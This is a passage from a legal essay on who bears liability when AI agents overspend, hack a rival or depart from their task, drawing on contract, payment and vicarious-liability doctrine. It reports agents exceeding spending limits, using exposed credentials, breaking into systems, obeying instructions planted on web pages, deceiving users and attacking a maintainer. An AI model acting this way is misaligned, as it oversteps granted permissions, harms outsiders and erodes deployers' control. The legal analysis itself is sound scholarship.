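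Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because its customers had been mistaken about the price. The majority stressed that the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always gave the same output. It therefore looked at what the programmer, Boonen, knew from the time of programming until the contract was made. It asked whether he had known, or had reason to know, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the software running. The majority saw no reason to undo the trades, and Quoine lost on the contract claim.

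Jonathan Mance, one of the five judges, dissented. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. The next morning, B2C2 had reacted as such a trader would, emailing Quoine the words "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept the risk of every obvious malfunction.

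The majority's test is difficult to apply to an AI agent because nobody programs its prices. The developer trains a general model, the deployer writes some instructions, and the same instructions may lead to different orders on different days. The trial judge had already said that the law would need to develop for computers that could be said to have minds of their own. The majority would also count the knowledge of a person who runs the program, discovers a mistake and lets the program continue in order to profit, and this part of its reasoning does carry over to AI agents. It could cover a sales manager who watches the wholesaler's agent pay ten times the market price and leaves the seller's own agent running.

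In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a rule closer to Mance's in article 7 of its Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025). Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the article attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent this attribution. The Model Law expressly covers non-deterministic systems, but it has no force in a country until that country enacts it.

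Under the exception in Article 8, the other party cannot rely on an action if the deployer could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the deployer did not expect it. The drafters made the article optional because they thought existing law was generally adequate and worried that a separate rule might interfere with it.

In case A the wholesaler would probably fail under article 8, because a $50,000 order looks ordinary and gives the seller no reason to suspect a problem. An order for fifty years' supply would give the seller a reason. The wholesaler might also struggle to show that it could not have expected the overspending, because the test is objective and every published incident of an agent ignoring its limits makes such behaviour easier to foresee. Similarly, a deployer whose developer has warned that the model may treat anything not prohibited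 as allowed would find it hard to show that it could not have expected a purchase from an unlisted supplier.

The European Law Institute, a private body that drafts model laws, adopted principles and model rules on consumers' digital assistants in 2025 (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026). These rules are not legislation, and they would not help the wholesaler because they concern consumer contracts. Their 2026 document, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, is a working draft of terms that businesses could put in their own contracts. The Institute had not approved it as of May.

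### When the agent can reach a consumer's bank account

American payment law has a blunter rule for consumers who let somebody else use their accounts. Regulation E limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised electronic transfers, such as those a thief makes with a stolen debit card. Section 1005.2(m) defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access to, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised.

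The official commentary applies the exclusion to people who exceed their authority. If a consumer lends a relative a debit card to withdraw $50 and the relative withdraws $500, the consumer is liable for the full $500. Only notifying the bank protects the consumer from liability for later withdrawals. The bank does not have to ask what the consumer told the relative.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, does not appear to have applied this rule to AI agents. The company running the agent could plausibly count as the person to whom the consumer gave access, or the agent could count as a tool, in which case the consumer made the transfer. Either way, if a shopper tells an agent to spend no more than $100 and it spends $600, the bank probably won't have to refund the loss. A consumer whose agent was hijacked by a thief has a better argument, because the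 consumer never gave the thief access.

Riedl and Desai's expectation that the payment system would catch many of agents' mistakes therefore seems less likely to hold for bank accounts than for credit cards, which come under different rules. Regulation E would not help the wholesaler anyway, because it protects only consumer accounts.

### People who never dealt with the agent

In case B, the agent broke into a rival's computer system. The rival accepted no order and shipped no goods, so it has no contract to enforce under apparent authority or the statutes on automated contracts, which cover transactions between willing parties. Article 7 of the Model Law identifies the person behind an automated action, but UNCITRAL explains in its guide that the article leaves liability to other law.

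A deployer's permission does not bind outsiders either. In *Amazon.com Services LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*, which Venable discusses, Amazon objected to an AI shopping agent that entered its site on customers' behalf. The customers had allowed the agent to use their accounts, but the district court treated Amazon's ban on automated access as decisive and issued a preliminary injunction. Baker McKenzie reports that the injunction is on hold until the pending appeal is decided.

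The rival might be able to rely on ratification, since American courts have sometimes held principals liable for wrongs they knowingly adopted afterwards. If the wholesaler's managers learned how the agent had obtained the rival's prices and used them anyway, the rival could argue that they had adopted the break-in. If they deleted the prices and apologised, that argument would fail, and the rival would need a rule that makes the wholesaler liable for harm it neither ordered nor accepted.

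## Respondeat superior: making the deployer answer as an employer does

Respondeat superior makes an employer pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. English lawyers usually call this vicarious liability.

A claimant must prove three things: that the wrongdoer was an employee, that the employee committed a wrong, and that the wrong fell within the scope of the job. Suppose a bakery's delivery van hits a cyclist. If the driver runs an independent courier business, the bakery normally owes nothing because it is not the driver's employer. If the driver is an employee who was driving carefully when the cyclist swerved into the van, there is no wrong for the bakery to answer for. If the employee was careless but had borrowed the van for a camping trip, the accident probably fell outside the scope of the job. But if the employee drove carelessly on the delivery round,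 the bakery pays, even if it was careful itself.

One reason for the rule is that the bakery, unlike the cyclist, can train, supervise and dismiss its drivers. Another is that the bakery keeps the profit from its deliveries. Diamantis, in *Algorithms Acting Badly*, explains that corporate law treats employees' conduct as the corporation's own for these two reasons, and argues that both extend to a corporation's algorithms. A third reason is the employer's ability to pay. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, points out that the rule protects victims when the agent has no money, which is always the case with an AI agent. Finally, it seems unfair to leave the loss with a victim who had no part in the business or its hiring.

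Of the reasons for holding employers liable, control applies least well to AI. A wholesaler that rents an AI purchasing agent can narrow its permissions or switch it off, but can't retrain the model.

### Three tests of scope

Most hard cases depend on the third step, for which courts have used several tests. The test in section 228 of the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), the predecessor of the current Restatement, focuses on the employee's purpose. The act must be of the kind the employee was hired to perform, happen substantially within the authorised hours and places, and be at least partly intended to serve the employer. If the employee deliberately used force, the employer must also have had some reason to expect it.

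An employer can be liable even when the employee's purpose of serving it is very muddled. In *Nelson v. American-West African Line* (1936), a drunken boatswain hit a sailor who was asleep in his bunk, ordered him to get up and start work, and kept hitting him. The court held that the shipowner could be liable because the boatswain might have thought he was acting in the ship's interest.

*Ira S. Bushey and Sons v. United States* (1968), which also involved a drunken sailor, showed the limits of this test. A Coast Guard ship was under repair in Bushey's floating drydock in Brooklyn. A seaman came back drunk from shore leave at night and, for no reason anyone could discover, turned some wheels on the drydock wall that controlled the valves letting water in. The drydock flooded and the ship slid off its supports.

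Judge Henry Friendly held the government liable even though nobody could explain how the seaman might have thought his actions would help the Coast Guard. He reasoned that an enterprise cannot justly disclaim responsibility for accidents that are characteristic of its activities. Crews had to cross the drydock to reach their ship, and sailors on leave often get drunk, so damage of this general sort was foreseeable even if the precise damage was not. Friendly added that the government would not have been liable if a seaman had recognised the drydock's guard as his wife's lover and shot him.

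English courts ask whether the wrong was closely connected with the work. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the warden of a school boarding house had sexually abused boys in his care. He acted only for himself, so the school's owners would not have been liable under a strict purpose test. The House of Lords held them liable because they had entrusted the boys' care to the warden, and the abuse was closely connected with that task.

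The UK Supreme Court limited the test in *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain, resented a disciplinary warning. When Morrisons gave him payroll data to pass on to its outside auditors, he kept a copy and published the details of nearly 100,000 employees online. Two lower courts held Morrisons liable, but the Supreme Court disagreed. It was not enough that Skelton's job had given him the opportunity, because publishing the data was not part of his job and he did it to harm his employer. Motive therefore still matters in England, although *Lister* shows that a selfish motive does not always free the employer from liability.

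### When the employer has forbidden the act

In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus driver pulled his horses across the road to block a rival's bus, which overturned. The company argued that it had given its drivers printed cards telling them not to race or obstruct other buses, but it lost. Mr Justice Willes said that the law would be futile if an employer could escape liability by giving secret instructions to its servant. The driver was doing his job, although in a way the company had forbidden.

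Mr Justice Blackburn illustrated the limit of an employer's liability with the example of a footman. If the footman takes the reins of the carriage because he thinks this will help his master, he is doing somebody else's job, and the master is not liable if the carriage crashes. Lawyers still distinguish between instructions about how to do a job and instructions that say what the job is.

An instruction such as "never enter a computer system without permission" is like the bus company's card. It tells the agent how to do its task, so it does not by itself put a break-in outside the scope. An instruction such as "answer customers' questions and do nothing else" is more likely to limit the scope, because an agent that orders stock despite it looks more like the footman. Even then, a court would probably look beyond the wording to how the deployer set the agent up. A deployer that gives a customer-service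 agent the company's purchasing credentials has more or less made purchasing part of its job.

A prohibition can even count against the deployer. Under *Bushey*, the victim wants to show that the harm was a characteristic risk of the activity, and a written instruction forbidding the conduct is good evidence that the deployer foresaw the risk. The instruction is still worth writing because it may prevent the harm and would help the deployer if the victim also sued for negligence.

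### Software in the employee's place

An AI agent can't agree to an employment contract, so the rule, read literally, doesn't apply to it. English courts have extended vicarious liability to relationships "akin to employment", such as the one between a Catholic teaching order and its brothers. But the brothers were people who could clearly commit wrongs of their own, and it is less clear that an AI agent can.

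Lior applies to AI the factors American courts use to identify a servant, including the master's control over the details of the work, the skill involved and the length of the relationship. She finds that AI satisfies most of them. Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, proposes a shorter test, under which a corporation employs an algorithm if it exercises substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. The corporation would then be liable as if the algorithm were a human employee. He warns that some companies have already noticed the gap in the law and are automating work to limit their liability.

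It is hard to defend a rule that makes the wholesaler pay when a clerk breaks into a rival's system but not when software that replaced the clerk does the same. This is a good reason to hold deployers liable as employers are, but it doesn't settle the details of the rule. A later essay, *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023), sets out criteria for any such rule, including good outcomes for victims and a realistic chance of adoption, and concludes that most of the available models fail them.

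### Several possible employers

Applying the rule also requires identifying the employer, and an AI agent may have several candidates for that role. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, list the companies that train the model, host it and build the product around it, the suppliers of its tools, and the user. Each shapes what the agent does, and the user can neither see nor change most of what the others contribute. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, agrees that agency law currently lacks adequate tools for hidden principals, but would adapt that law rather than abandon it.

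Lior would look for the person best able to monitor, supervise and guide the AI. In one of her examples, a company uses an algorithm that turns out to discriminate. If the company helped choose what the algorithm optimised and then acted on the results, she treats the company as the sole principal, even though it could not have predicted the discrimination. If the designer had built those choices in beforehand, the case for sharing responsibility would be stronger.

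*A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) leaves open whether the user or the developer should be treated as the employer. An autonomous machine performs tasks for its user, which makes the user look like the employer, but it behaves as its designers prepared it to, which points to the developer. Scholars who appear to recommend the same rule may therefore be holding different companies liable. Cheong and colleagues, for instance, discuss respondeat superior mainly as a way to hold the AI provider liable.

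Courts have faced a similar problem with borrowed workers. In *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins and Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver negligently injured someone. The stevedores could tell him what to lift but not how to work the controls, and the House of Lords held the harbour authority liable as his employer. Similarly, the wholesaler tells its agent what to buy, but the developer has largely determined how the agent buys it, so the case is an awkward precedent for holding the deployer liable. The analogy is imperfect, though, because the wholesaler also grants the agent's permissions and can stop it at any time. In 2005 the English Court of Appeal accepted that two companies can both be vicariously liable for the same worker, which seems a better fit for an agent that two companies control.

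The problem gets worse when agents delegate to other agents. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, imagine a man who pays a company to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. The company's AI system plans the route and hires an airline and a drone firm through their own AI systems. No human takes part in these decisions. The drone malfunctions and drops the cake on a woman, who sues the man and all three companies.

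Gabison and Xian don't give a verdict. Under the ordinary rules, the man should escape liability, because he bought a delivery service and had no control over how it worked. The drone firm is the obvious employer of its own software. The delivery company would argue that it is not vicariously liable for the drone firm's wrongs because the firm was an independent contractor. The woman could reply that the company was itself careless in choosing or supervising the firm. Gabison and Xian add that where courts cannot separate the causes of a harm, they may impose joint and several liability, which lets the victim recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible.

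### What counts as the agent's wrong

Even if the wholesaler counts as an employer, it is liable only for wrongs, and some wrongs require a state of mind. Deceit requires knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is true. If a court requires the AI agent itself to have that state of mind, it may find none, and a deployer would escape liability for a lie that would have made it liable if an employee had told it.

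Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law should stop looking for an AI program's intentions. Negligence law already judges conduct without examining a person's state of mind, by comparing it with that of a reasonable person, and contract law judges a party's words in a similar way. They propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule for humans requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

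They also explain why a stricter standard for software is not unfair. The law sometimes insists on proof of a guilty mind because people who fear punishment for honest mistakes will keep quiet or avoid useful activities. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court required proof that the speaker understood the threatening nature of his words, partly for this reason. Software has no liberty to protect and is not frightened into silence. (The people who deploy it can be, and a deployer worried about lawsuits may withdraw a useful agent. But that is an objection to strict liability in general, and it applies to human employees too.)

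Ayres and Balkin's proposal contains two different rules. The first makes the deployer liable when the agent's act falls short of an external standard. The second makes the deployer liable when it was careless in choosing, setting up or running the agent. Suppose the wholesaler tested its agent, restricted its permissions and monitored it, and the agent still broke into the rival's system. The wholesaler pays under the first rule, as it would for a clerk, but may owe nothing under the second. Ayres and Balkin also say that nobody should get a reduced duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one, and only the first rule is fully consistent with that principle.

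Huberman develops the first rule through the example of a self-driving car that misses a stop sign and hits a pedestrian. He asks whether a reasonable driver would have seen the sign. If so, the car's conduct counts as a wrong, and nobody has to examine the software to find out why the car missed the sign. He takes a similar point from Ryan Abbott, who compares a human crane operator with a computer that does the same job. Each misjudges the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by. Abbott would judge both by the same standard because the outward mistake and the victim's injury are the same.

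This comparison with a person works well for driving and break-ins but is harder to apply to work that no person could do. An agent that checks 10,000 supplier records in a minute might be expected to notice a fraud that would get past any clerk. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no professional baseline like the one that licensing, professional codes and malpractice cases have built up for doctors and brokers. Benchmarks rank models but don't give courts a standard of acceptable conduct.

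Other proposals would supply the missing state of mind differently. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) would impose legal duties on AI agents directly. "Its wrong" would then have a literal meaning, because the agent would have its own duty to breach, though someone else would still have to pay for the breach.

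### Can an AI agent act outside the scope of its job?

Lior argues that an AI agent cannot pursue the kind of independent course of conduct that takes an employee outside the scope of employment under section 7.07 of the current Restatement. An employer is liable only for what an employee does at work, but an AI agent has no private life because it serves its principal from the moment someone switches it on. In her view the danger is "excessive loyalty", where the agent takes bizarre or extreme measures to complete its task. The deployer would therefore be strictly liable for any harm the agent did.

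Lior also rejects Yavar Bathaee's suggestion that vicarious liability should mainly cover autonomous AI in critical settings or where a failure is likely to hurt other people. She argues that this line is too unclear because opaque software can put others at risk on either side of it.

Cheong and colleagues start from much the same observation but conclude that the doctrine does not fit AI agents. Courts decide the scope of employment by looking at human failings, such as drunkenness, tiredness and private grudges. AI agents have none of these, so the tests can't be applied to them. Cheong and colleagues do accept the intuition behind the rule, that liability should rest with whoever is best placed to manage the risk.

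Their objection is strongest against the purpose test and weaker against *Bushey*, where the drunkenness mattered only because it was a typical hazard of running a ship with a crew. AI agents have typical hazards of their own. They keep trying after they meet a barrier, treat silence as permission and obey instructions from strangers. A court can ask whether one of these hazards caused the harm without attributing a human failing like drunkenness to the agent.

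Lior's position has a different weakness. If every harm an agent causes is within scope and no further wrong is needed, the deployer pays even when the agent did nothing wrong, whereas the bakery does not pay when its careful driver hits a cyclist who swerved. Huberman objects that such absolute liability is foreign to tort law. He requires a wrong and limits scope to harms that fall within the characteristic risks of deploying the machine for its task.

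Huberman's limit can be quite narrow. He borrows the example of a car that experiments with saving energy, starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery, and kills someone with carbon monoxide. He suggests that this harm may fall outside the scope because it is not related to driving. One could equally argue that unexpected experiments are exactly the risk of deploying a machine that experiments. The answer depends on whether the court defines the risk by the human job the machine has taken over or by how the machine behaves. The second seems better, because the deployer chose a machine that behaves that way.

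### The result in cases A and B

In case A, the $50,000 order falls within the scope of the agent's job under all three tests, because the wholesaler deployed it to buy stock. The seller's claim still fails at the second step, because exceeding a private spending limit is not a wrong against a seller who wanted the order. The seller has to rely on apparent authority or the rules on automated contracts instead.

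Suppose the agent had also told the seller, falsely, that a director had approved the order. That could be a wrong, since a reasonable buyer would not have said it. The lie served the purchase, false statements are a known risk of AI models, and dealing with sellers was the agent's job, so each test again supports holding the wholesaler liable, and an American court might well do so. In England, the seller would also have to overcome *Armagas v Mundogas* (1986), in which the House of Lords held that an employer is not vicariously liable for an employee's lie about the employee's own authority unless the employer had itself created the appearance of that authority. Even a successful claim would usually bring the seller less than enforcing the contract would. If the seller took the goods back after spending $2,000 on shipping, it could recover the $2,000 but not the profit it had expected.

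Respondeat superior could make the most difference in Case B. A human buyer who broke into the rival's system and destroyed its data would plainly have committed a wrong. If the court judges the agent by the same standard and treats the wholesaler as its employer, the only remaining question is whether the agent acted within the scope of its employment.

Under section 228, the rival would argue that the agent acted with a purpose to serve its employer, because it was looking for prices to help the wholesaler buy better. The wholesaler would argue that hacking is different in kind from buying. The rival has the better argument, because checking competitors' prices is ordinary purchasing work and an employee can commit a crime within the scope of employment. The scale of the destruction makes the result less certain.

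Under *Bushey*, much depends on how the court describes the risk. It could describe the risk as the destruction of a competitor's database, which is not a typical hazard of a purchasing department. But if it describes the risk as an AI agent using access that nobody granted in order to finish a task, the wholesaler should pay the $1,000,000, because that is a known hazard of AI agents, as the exposed credentials in the California earnings incident show. This argument would have been much weaker a few years ago, and it gets stronger with each incident that developers publish.

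Under the close connection test, an English court that accepted the analogy with employment would probably find for the rival. The wholesaler would cite *Morrison* and say that its agent's task merely provided the opportunity for the wrong. But Skelton was trying to hurt his employer, while the agent was trying to do what the wholesaler had asked, so case B is closer to *Limpus*.

The tests can give different results if an outsider hijacks the agent and uses it to attack the rival. The agent is then serving the outsider, so the wholesaler would probably win under section 228. It would also have a good argument under *Morrison*, since the attack was not part of the agent's work. It could still lose under *Bushey*, because obeying the wrong person is one of the best-documented hazards of deploying an AI agent.

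## Frolic and detour: releasing the deployer when the agent departs from its task

In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a horse-drawn cart knocked down a man crossing a street in the City of London. The cart's owner said that it had no business being there. In a passage that a Ghanaian judge later repeated in *Attorney-General v. Dadey* (1971), Baron Parke told the jury that a master must still pay if his servant, while out on the master's business, makes a detour to call on a friend. The master avoids liability only if the servant was "going on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the injured man.

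Courts still use Parke's words. A detour is a small departure from the job that leaves the employer liable under respondeat superior, while a frolic is a large one that frees the employer. Courts distinguish them by how far the employee went, for how long and for whose benefit. The bakery's driver makes a detour by leaving the delivery round for five minutes to post a letter, but goes on a frolic by travelling forty miles to watch a football match. No fixed line separates the two. The judge in *Dadey* treated the degree of deviation as a question of fact for the trial court, so similar journeys can produce different results.

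Courts also disagree about whether an employer becomes liable again once the employee starts back. In the Exchequer Court of Canada's *Braun v. The King* (1946), a government driver had left his route on an outing that included returning empty beer bottles for a refund. He crashed on the return journey, and the court held the Crown liable because his frolic had ended by then. In *James v. J. S. Williams Son Inc*, according to LexPlug's case summary, an American court treated the return trip as part of the frolic, so the employer's liability did not resume when the employee turned back.

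### Whose purpose the act served

Section 7.07 of the current Restatement puts less weight on time and distance. Many employees now work at odd hours and away from the office, so when and where an employee acted is poor evidence of whether they were working. Under this section, an act falls outside the scope of employment if it was part of a separate course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

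In *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012), an employee on an out-of-town assignment caused a crash after going out to dinner. The Arizona Supreme Court held that he was outside the scope of his employment because the dinner did not serve his employer, which had no right to control how he spent the evening.

An employee can also depart from the job while still on the employer's premises. In *Tiffany Vargas et al. v. Riverbend Management LLC* (Horton, 2024), a McDonald's worker in Maine shouted a racial slur at two customers in the car park, shortly after serving them. Maine's highest court held that the restaurant's owner was not vicariously liable, although the man was on shift. Justice Horton drew on the Restatement's illustrations, including one about a junior manager at a fast-food restaurant dealing with an abusive customer. The employer is liable if the manager slams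 his fist into a stack of trays and one hits the customer, because handling complaints is the manager's job, but not if he follows the customer outside and assaults him.

Under the Restatement's comments, an employer is not released merely because an employee did the work carelessly or mistakenly. An employee who disregards instructions may also still be doing the job, as the bus driver in *Limpus* was.

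### Departures that are attempts to finish the task

Lior points out that an AI agent has no private life to leave its work for. A court that wanted to apply section 7.07 would also need a substitute for the employee's intention. *Operational Agency* (2026) suggests looking at how far the system's behaviour was directed at a goal. On that approach, most of the ways an agent exceeds its mandate look like part of its work.

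The coding agent that deleted three wrong virtual machines filled a gap in its instructions badly, which is a mistake in doing the job. The agents that uploaded files to public websites disobeyed a stated limit, but disobedience alone is not a frolic, and they did it to share files they needed for their task.

The agent that tried exposed credentials while looking for earnings figures used forbidden means to pursue an authorised end. *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 essay, gives an extreme example of this kind of departure, in which an agent told to book a flight kidnaps the son of an airline's chief executive to exchange him for the tickets. The essay would hold users responsible for what their agents do unless the model "wildly violates" the scope of its employment. A kidnapping presumably qualifies, even though the agent is still trying to get the tickets.

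The Restatement lets a court infer a private purpose from how extreme an act is. This inference is usually sound for people, because an employee who does something extreme at work probably has a personal reason. It is much weaker for software, because an agent may do something extreme simply because nothing in its training or permissions ruled it out.

Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) uses HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to argue that an agent that defies its principal's instructions and goes off on a frolic of its own is no longer anybody's agent. But HAL tells the surviving astronaut that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it. One could therefore read the murders as a terrible way of carrying out the mission, in which case even HAL was not on a frolic.

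An agent misdirected by an outsider resembles a deceived employee, who has not left the employer's service. If a stranger plants an instruction on a web page and the wholesaler's agent obeys it by sending out customer files, the deployer's case for release seems stronger here because the agent has served the stranger. But the agent is like an employee who sends money to a criminal because a forged email from "the director" made the payment seem part of the job. An employee who sent the money in return for a bribe would have left the employer's service.

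An agent that takes up an aim nobody gave it is a better candidate for a frolic. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. A human programmer who did this would closely resemble the manager in the car park. But the agent's operator had reportedly told it to respond to activity on GitHub and to blog, so the operator could not easily call the post unrelated to the task.

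### Sorting departures by their logs

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) tries to identify when an agent has departed from its task without asking about the software's intent. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on how people plan and act together. Yao claims that AI agents behave as if they shared plans with their users, and that harm often follows when they stop behaving that way, but does not claim that they really share plans.

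Yao distinguishes three types of interaction and matches each to existing law. In pure tool use, a person directs the software step by step, as with a calculator, and the law on defective products and inadequate warnings applies.

In collaborative planning, the person usually sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor, where the client is generally not liable for wrongs the contractor commits in doing the work. Sometimes the roles are reversed and a person acts on the software's advice, as when the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao draws on the law of professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation for that situation.

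In autonomous drift, the agent changes its goals or starts acting without checking with the user. Yao calls this a "computational frolic". The user's liability ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for designing a system that could drift this way.

The evidence comes from the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions and the agent's outputs, tool calls and approvals. Yao would have courts ask four questions about the harmful step:

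- Did the log contain an overall goal set by a person?
- Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible act or one affecting outsiders, without confirmation?

Whether there was a frolic depends largely on the second question. If the chain exists, the agent was still pursuing the user's goal, even if it had no permission to take that step.

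Yao applies this to an incident that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not afford that, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao does not treat the sponsorship as a frolic, because it was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. If the agent is compared to a contractor, Heyneman's liability would depend on whether he controlled or knowingly approved the means it used.

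That comparison has two weaknesses. First, the contractor rule protects clients from claims for wrongs such as negligence, but the organisers' claim against Heyneman would be for breach of contract, and an independent contractor can bind a client through apparent authority just as an employee can. Second, the rule depends on the client's lack of control. Section 7.07 defines an employee by the employer's right to control how the work is done, whether or not the employer uses it. A wholesaler that can restrict its agent's tools, require approval for each step and stop the agent at any moment has a broader right of control than most employers.

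Yao's main example of drift is a companion chatbot, drawn from lawsuits against Character Technologies, that gradually begins to encourage self-harm although the user never asked for it. Yao concludes that the user is not liable, but the user is the victim, and nobody was trying to hold the victim liable. The frolic doctrine adds nothing in this case because product liability would give the same result without it.

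The four questions are still useful because they apply to a single step rather than a whole incident, and they replace a vague argument about how far an agent strayed with one about records. For the agent that attacked the software maintainer, for instance, a court could separately examine the operator's original instructions, the writing of the post, and its publication without review.

### Who keeps the log

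A wholesaler that rents a purchasing agent may see only a summary of what the agent did, while the software firm keeps the full log on its servers. A business that runs an agent on its own machines may have the full log itself, but the victim normally has none of these records.

Whoever keeps the log has an interest in what it contains. The developer would like it to show that the wholesaler approved the risky step, or at least that the step served the wholesaler's task, while the wholesaler would like it to show neither. Yao therefore wants tamper-evident logs, and would let courts draw an adverse inference or shift the burden of proof if the party in charge of logging produces incomplete or selective records.

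A claimant who relies on respondeat superior ordinarily has to prove that the employee was acting within the scope of employment. That rule makes sense when witnesses saw the cart and the driver can say where he was going, but much less sense when the only evidence is on the deployer's computers. If courts allow a frolic exemption for AI agents, the deployer should have to prove the frolic by producing the agent's instructions, its permissions at the time and the log. The exemption should fail if the log is missing.

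The wholesaler could have asked its software supplier to keep the log for longer than thirty days before renting the agent, while the rival whose data the agent destroyed had no such chance. That is a reason for the wholesaler to bear the consequences of the missing log, even if this seems harsh. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, already advise companies to keep records of authority limits, permissions, testing, monitoring and approval gates. They expect the gap between the authority a company granted and the action its agent took to become evidence on supervision and foreseeability.

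Even a complete log can be misleading, because it may include the agent's own account of what it was doing, such as the "declared subgoals" in Yao's chain. Many of the agents in METR's catalogue were deceptive, so courts should give more weight to commands, file changes and permission records than to the agent's explanations.

### Whether a frolic should free the deployer

The case for an exemption starts from the limits on what a deployer can foresee and control. A wholesaler can insure against late deliveries because it has some idea how often they happen. It cannot easily price the risk of an act that nobody has seen an agent commit before, and it may be unable to prevent it. Diamantis (2020) argues that liability is unproductive when a corporation lacks enough control over an algorithm to fix it. The Restatement's rationale for human employees is similar, in that an employer cannot effectively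 control the risk of intentional misconduct unconnected with the assigned work.

As under *Bushey*, the outcome depends largely on how specifically the deployer has to foresee the harm. Yao discusses Lior's argument that alignment failures are foreseeable as a class, and accepts that this helps to establish a duty of care, but not to divide fault between several parties. If the deployer could foresee the class, that should be enough to rule out an exemption, because a deployer can take away tools the agent doesn't need without knowing which system it will break into.

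H2O's *Tort Liability* (2025), an open textbook chapter, explains that human agents are liable for their own wrongs even when the principal is not. If the bakery escapes liability for the trip to the football match, the cyclist can still sue the driver. When an AI agent departs from its task, there is no human agent to sue, so releasing the deployer leaves the victim with the entire loss unless the developer is liable.

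One response would be to create a defendant that victims could sue. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes housing AI agents in limited-liability entities called "A-corps". The proposal also relies on existing doctrines that can hold an entity's owners liable, and considers strengthening respondeat superior if those prove too weak. The wholesaler's agent was not housed in such an entity, so for now the objection holds.

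### Mandates that are narrow only on paper

An exemption would also reward careful drafting. The wholesaler could instruct its agent to "use public websites only and never break the law", then make it more useful by giving it stored passwords, unrestricted internet access and the ability to run any command. After a break-in, the wholesaler would cite the instruction and say that the agent had left its job.

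The essay with the kidnapping example defines the scope of an agent's work by the user agreement, the developer's standing instructions and the user's prompts. People who might later be defendants write all three, so one sentence in a user agreement could put every unlawful act outside that scope.

In the Maine case, Horton gave weight to the restaurant's ban on discrimination because the owner had trained staff on it and dismissed the worker within a week. He added that an employer's failure to enforce a nominal policy could support vicarious liability. A court could likewise ask what a deployer did to make its written limits effective.

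Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, suggest a more concrete measure, which is the scope for which the deployer configured the agent. In their example, a government department's AI agent has authority to refund fees of up to 5,000 rupees. An outsider gives it a false instruction, and it pays someone who is not entitled to a refund. The refund is under the ceiling, so it is within the agent's authority, and the department is probably bound.

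Scope set by technical controls is harder to fake than scope set in writing. If the wholesaler lets its agent use the whole internet, then the agent's scope includes the whole internet. If the wholesaler restricts the agent to ten supplier websites and the agent gets around the restriction, the wholesaler can reasonably argue that the agent departed from its task. An exemption limited to such cases would at least encourage deployers to build barriers, but it would not help the victim, whose loss is the same however good the barrier was.

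The victim also cannot see the agent's mandate beforehand, so the rival in case B could not have protected itself by reading it, however honestly and precisely it was written. Private limits are a reasonable basis for settling disputes between the deployer and the developer, who both know about them, but a poor reason for refusing to compensate a stranger.

Some commentators would never allow the exemption. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* treats AI agents as tools whose actions belong to their owners. On this view, an agent cannot go on a frolic, just as Morison's cart could not. Courts have not yet decided whether to treat agents as tools or as employees. As of October 2026, Darapaneni and colleagues knew of no court that had ruled on an agent's act as such. California has already barred defendants from arguing simply that the AI acted autonomously.

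### What the deployer still owes

An employer that is not liable for an employee's frolic can still be liable for its own negligence. Under section 7.05 of the Restatement, a principal is liable for harm caused by its negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. The H2O chapter gives the example of a pizza shop that hires a driver who it knows drives blindfolded.

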